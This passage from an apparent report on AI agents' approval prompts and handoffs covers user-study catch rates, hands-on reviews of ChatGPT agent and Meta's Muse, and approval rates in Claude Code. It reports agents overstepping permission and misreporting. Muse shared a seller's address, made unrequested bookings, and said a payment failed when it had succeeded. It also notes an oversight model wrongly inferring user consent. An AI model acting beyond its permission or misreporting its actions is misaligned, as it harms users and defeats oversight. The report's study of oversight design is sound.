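| Sparing agent, full prompt | 50 | 28 minutes | 0.80 × 0.76 ≈ 61% |
| Cautious agent, short prompt | 120 | 33 minutes | 0.96 × 0.45 ≈ 43% |

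The sparing agent would take less of the user's time and stop more errors, although it asks before fewer of the risky actions. This depends on catch rates from one small experiment, but the agent would keep its advantage unless the full prompt's catch rate fell to about 55%.

### Exact details and clearer summaries

Some products request approval for an action with almost no detail about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions and Manus's default setting as examples of prompts such as "Allow this action?" with no context. For a train ticket, the missing details would be the date, stations, passenger, fare conditions and total price.

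In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding exact details raised the catch rate from 45% to 57%, and adding the user's instructions and the history raised it to 68%. With 20 people in each group, either increase could be partly luck, but the steady improvement makes it likely that the information helped. Participants also found the fuller prompts more work, rating the two fullest at 43 and 44 on a standard 0-to-100 workload scale, compared with 27 for the short prompt.

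The last improvement, to 76%, came from arranging the same facts around their combined effect. In the auditor example, the prompt explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it. People decided faster with this design than with the chronological log, but the evidence that they made better decisions is weak. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, each of the two designs had seven harmful approvals out of 30.

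A clear summary can also make people trust a wrong answer. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, the list of requirements was based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green check mark beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. The researchers suspect these marks contributed to the higher confidence in wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues use separate software to record what the agent does, rather than relying on the agent's own account. That software detected 89.2% of harmful steps in its own test, so a user might still see about one in nine without a useful description. At a checkout, software could similarly copy the date and price from the railway's order form instead of asking the agent to describe them.

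Highlighting changed details is promising but has little direct evidence behind it. Three people in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to see more clearly how the agent had altered its plan. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details of an action change after approval, but their experiment did not test this. If a fare rose from £62 to £71 while the user was away, a new prompt could show both prices so that the user wouldn't have to search an otherwise identical order for the change.

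### Requiring an active choice

In Tang's study, letting the recording play counted as approval, so a participant who had stopped paying attention approved everything. A prompt that stops the agent until the user answers prevents this. Li and colleagues compared a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every response, and an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious. The reminder helped more people notice that something was wrong than the notice did, and the alert helped more people than the reminder.

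However, most people missed the manipulation even with the alert. The group sizes in the paper are inconsistent, so the order of the three designs is more reliable than the exact rates. The alert also depended on software having already identified suspicious output, which a real agent might fail to do.

Users can click an approval button without thinking, but a confirmation with options, such as the 9:00 and the 10:30 train, makes them pick one. Participants in several studies wanted something like this. One person in Tang's study asked for the top three products, and four in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to propose another option when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action. Morae's users chose from such lists, and they made more choices that matched their preferences than they did with Operator.

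Asking the user to choose catches a mistake only if the agent's options differ on the detail that is wrong. If the user wanted to travel on Friday and both trains leave on Saturday, picking the earlier one does not fix the mistake. A person in a hurry might also always take the first option. Researchers could test whether recalling a detail catches more mistakes than approving it by showing two groups the same wrong ticket, one with an "Approve" button and the other with a blank field for the day of travel. The second group's order would go through only if the day they entered matched the ticket, so they would have to recall which day they wanted before the agent could buy it.

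## Evidence from use: delays, failed handoffs and approval rates

The day after OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT's cloud browser in August 2026, a MacStories reviewer tried it on a Mac and an iPhone, with mixed results (*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*). The feature did not work at all in Safari on the Mac, and some websites' security measures prevented the login. At other times ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel did not appear.

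The reviewer had more success on the iPhone. On a site with a simple username and password, the secure form appeared, the reviewer signed in, and the agent answered questions about the account. Apple's affiliate link dashboard had a CAPTCHA, which the reviewer passed by hand after several challenges. Both logins then also worked from the Mac, because the sessions were in the cloud browser.

A recall test would count the frozen takeovers as successes because the agent correctly recognized that it needed the user, even though the user could not do what it asked. The MacStories review is good evidence that this can happen, since the reviewer saw it firsthand. But the review covers one person and a few sites on the feature's first full day, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since.

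### Other hands-on tests

A simple online purchase can involve several takeovers. In Android Authority's 2025 test of ChatGPT agent, the reviewer helped the agent past a CAPTCHA at Walmart, and the agent then filled a basket with pizza ingredients within four minutes. At the checkout it needed him again for a second CAPTCHA, a login and the payment details. He decided not to log in, so the order was not completed.

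On other tasks, the same agent often got stuck in a loop until the reviewer stepped in. When a page was slow to respond, the agent sometimes pressed the back button twice, landed on the home page and restarted the search, which wasted several minutes.

Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, also works in a remote browser. In Mint's *I tried Meta’s Muse AI agent*, a Wall Street Journal columnist bought a rain poncho by taking control and typing in her card number. She also logged in to a childcare-booking site by hand, and Muse made the reservations while she made lunch. In PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*, Muse struggled with all three test errands, and one checkout did not go through even after the tester had shared credentials and connected apps one by one.

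Reuters ran a more systematic test in November, described in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). It gave Muse $200 and two weeks to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse asked for approval before completing purchases, stayed within the budget and bought five items. Two arrived by the deadline, two came a day later, and one had not arrived when Reuters published the results.

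Muse also reached a dead end 11 times while trying to complete a purchase. It tried three times to buy a skincare set from Ulta, one of Meta's partners, before buying from Sephora. Ulta said its automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests, but Meta denied that Ulta was blocking the agent. At Kohl's, the shopper had to leave the app to buy anything. Muse completed five of 16 attempted purchases if each dead end counts as a separate attempt, but some attempts were repeats at the same shop.

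### Walmart's checks and Meta's Muse

Walmart had agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its human-verification checks still interrupted the agent in fall 2026. Walmart said it had not intended the checks to stop Muse, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), relaying an article in The Verge, also reports that several users had trouble completing Walmart purchases. Walmart's acknowledgment strengthens the evidence from users' complaints, but neither article gives a count.

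Meta's agreement with Walmart evidently did not carry over to the software that screens Walmart's visitors. Zillow has acknowledged that its own defenses sometimes catch agents it otherwise permits. A user sees the same stalled task whether a site has banned the agent or blocked it by accident.

In the Reuters test, Muse also had trouble at Walmart, which in October had started requiring shoppers to sign in before completing a purchase through Muse. Muse could not get past the login and bought a toy from another shop. Meta called signing in "expected behaviour" for the shopper. It is unclear whether Muse asked the tester to sign in. If it didn't, it missed a handoff that might have allowed the Walmart purchase to go through.

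In late November, Walmart gave Muse another way to order, through software that Walmart built for agents, without clicking through the website (etailment's *Walmart*, 2026). The shopper signs in and creates a separate profile for the agent. According to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*, the shopper can require approval for every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200 without asking.

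The new system should remove the CAPTCHAs and replace several handoffs with one decision at the start. Access was by invitation at launch, and Walmart still requires a person to approve every purchase an agent makes outside the system.

### Decodo's comparison of 45 tools

In *Agentic Capability Report*, Kazlauskas (2026) scored 45 tools on ten capabilities. Most of the score depends on how clearly each company describes a capability in its public documents. The report was published on the website of Decodo, which sells proxy servers and web-scraping tools to companies that automate browsing and so has a commercial interest in how readers judge browser agents.

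Of the 35 tools that fully document multistep tasks, 18 document no confirmation before an irreversible action. This suggests poor documentation, but a tool may require approval even if its help pages don't mention it.

The comparison also has apparent errors. Kazlauskas counts ten tools that document a confirmation step but names only nine. Gemini in Chrome is not among the nine, although Google's help page describes both confirmations and takeovers. The ranking lists "Gemini in Chrome" and "Chrome Gemini" separately with the same score, so it may include one product twice.

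Decodo lowered the scores of five tools after testing them. Fellou, which had the highest score for documentation, sometimes looped and could not get past CAPTCHAs. Devin finished two of ten tasks. These results are more relevant to everyday use than the documentation scores, but Decodo chose and graded the tests and has a commercial interest.

### How often users approve, interrupt or switch off prompts

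The best data on how users respond to approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its prompts are mostly requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Commands are often harder to judge than a date and a price in a browser task, so the figures are only a rough guide to browser agents.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic does not explain the difference, which could reflect changes in the users, the prompts or the method of counting.

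Many Claude Code users avoid its permission prompts. One in four interactive sessions starts in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told it not to ask again about running commands. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance.

Experience seems to change how people supervise the agent. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

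These two trends fit together because someone who has switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action when the agent proposes it, so interrupting is the main way left to stop one. The higher interruption rate may also mean that experienced users give the agent harder work. The study counted interruptions but not the mistakes that users overlooked, so the rate does not show that experienced users catch more errors. People who disliked the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

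### What a 97% approval rate can mean

An agent that is usually right should have a high approval rate even if its user reads every prompt. If users never refuse a correct action, the share of prompts they refuse equals the share of proposed actions that are wrong multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions they refuse. These invented cases all produce the same approval rate.

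| Proposed actions that are wrong | Catch rate | Prompts refused | Prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 97% |

The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish the perfectly attentive user in the first row from the user in the third, who misses most errors.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a user might reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach.

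To measure attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This catch rate is far below the 45% to 76% in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were harmful. Ordinary use is closer to one bad prompt among many harmless ones. If a shopper caught bad prompts at the lower rate, confirmations from an agent with 92% recall would stop only about 13% of its wrong actions.

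Shoppers might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and may have wanted to finish quickly. The decline over a session may also partly reflect differences between testers, because those being compared had seen different numbers of prompts. Anthropic also used the study to promote an alternative to manual approval. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

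The alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans.

Auto mode also misses cases that need a person. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 risky actions from real coding sessions, it let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action, for example by treating approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

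### Reported cases of missed handoffs

Matt Robb, a user in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. Muse later sent a message saying Robb was there, although he was not available.

Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, which relays an Associated Press report, adds that Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile but still expected it to ask before accepting an offer or sharing personal information. Muse may therefore have followed the setting but acted against his wishes. This was a missed handoff under Robb's understanding of the permission, but perhaps not under Meta's.

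The account is based on Robb's own description and screenshots, which do not show why Muse shared the address. Meta did acknowledge an error in another case, where Muse proposed a price $100 below the user's minimum.

PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta employees have also complained that Muse made a booking and took other actions they had not requested. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) traces the complaints to reporting by Reuters and mentions a message that contained random bank balances. The complaints are credible evidence of faults, since employees have little reason to embarrass their employer, but do not show how often the faults occur.

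An unwanted purchase can also happen after the user has approved the right one. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* concerns a hotel booking in California. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Muse told the journalist that the payment had failed when the card had been charged. Muse had made two reservations for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one. The summary is machine-written and was published without human review, so its details may be unreliable. If they are right, a confirmation before the first payment would not have prevented the problem, which the journalist discovered by checking the card and the booking afterwards.

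The evidence is weaker for Instinct, another personal agent. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026), a commentary article, reports that Instinct canceled a flight when the user had only asked a question, and that a restaurant charged a user a $200 no-show fee.

Agents also fail to ask for help when they are stuck, though this is rarely reported. Futurism quotes an early Operator user who was annoyed that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

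If the agent asks for approval and the buyer misses an error in the order, the buyer may end up worse off than if the agent had never asked. Media Drum World warns British shoppers that after tapping "yes" on a wrong order, they may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the agent could have failed. News reports describe a few failures, usually the most alarming, and almost never give the second number. Muse had more than ten million downloads by late November, so even rare mistakes could produce a steady supply of stories.

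Suppose, for illustration, that Muse makes a million purchases. If it fails to ask before one in 10,000 of them, 100 purchases will be unapproved. At one in 100, the number rises to 10,000, but journalists might report the same five cases at either rate.

Good reviews have the opposite limitation. Reuters bought five items and Muse asked for approval, which is encouraging. But an agent that failed to ask before 45% of purchases would still have about a 5% chance of asking all five times:

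0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

Five successes therefore rule out only a very unreliable agent. The Week's *Muse* reports that a New York Times writer also found that Muse would not buy anything without checking first. This makes a very high failure rate less likely, but it doesn't provide a count of purchases. Meta could estimate the failure rate by checking a random sample of its purchase records for valid approvals.

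### A time budget for one train ticket

Delegating an errand can save the user's attention even if the errand takes longer to finish. Attention is the time the user spends on the errand, while elapsed time also includes the agent's work and any wait for the user to respond.

All the times below are assumptions. The user could buy the ticket to Edinburgh by hand in eight minutes, and the agent needs six minutes of its own to complete the errand. The user takes two minutes to respond to each request but spends only five seconds of that reading the alert. Regaining context takes another 20 seconds for each request.

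With three handoffs, the user signs in, chooses a fare and approves the payment, including the bank's check. With one handoff, the user is already signed in and has specified the fare in the instructions. In the last column, the user gives up after three minutes when the sign-in takeover freezes, then buys the ticket by hand.

| User's attention (minutes:seconds) | By hand | Three handoffs | One handoff | Failed sign-in |
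|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 0:00 | 1:00 | 1:15 | 1:00 |
| Noticing requests | 0:00 | 0:15 | 0:05 | 0:05 |
| Regaining context | 0:00 | 1:00 | 0:20 | 0:20 |
| Acting | 7:15 | 2:00 | 0:55 | 10:15 |
| Checking the result | 0:45 | 0:45 | 0:45 | 0:45 |
| **Total attention** | **8:00** | **5:00** | **3:20** | **12:25** |
| **Elapsed time** | **8:00** | **16:45** | **11:15** | **15:20** |

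The elapsed time for the failed sign-in assumes that the agent reached the login page after one minute.

With three handoffs, the user saves three minutes of attention but waits more than twice as long for the ticket. That is a reasonable trade for someone with something else to do, unless the last cheap seat might sell out.

The three-minute saving is also easily lost. If the user needs one minute to get back to other work after each interruption, three interruptions cancel it. If the number of handoffs is cut to one, the user still saves time, provided that their instructions about the fare were right.

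A user who watched the agent from start to finish would see each request immediately and wouldn't have to catch up on what the agent had done. But they would still spend 9 minutes 45 seconds on the errand, longer than it would take to buy the ticket themselves.

Failed takeovers can quickly cancel the benefit. If a share *p* of errands ends like the last column and the rest need three handoffs, the user's average attention in minutes is

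5 + 7.42*p*.

This exceeds eight minutes once *p* is above about 40%. A reviewer on a feature's first day could easily see failures that often, but *p* might be close to zero for someone whose usual shop works every time.

Longer tasks can save users more time because they don't necessarily require more handoffs. When Android Authority's reviewer asked ChatGPT agent to compile a list of used cars from Facebook, he had to provide a security code, then watched for a few minutes and left for about ten. The agent returned details of two to three dozen cars. He estimated that making the list by hand would have taken at least a couple of hours. By that estimate, he would have saved well over an hour of attention even if he had spent 20 minutes checking the list.
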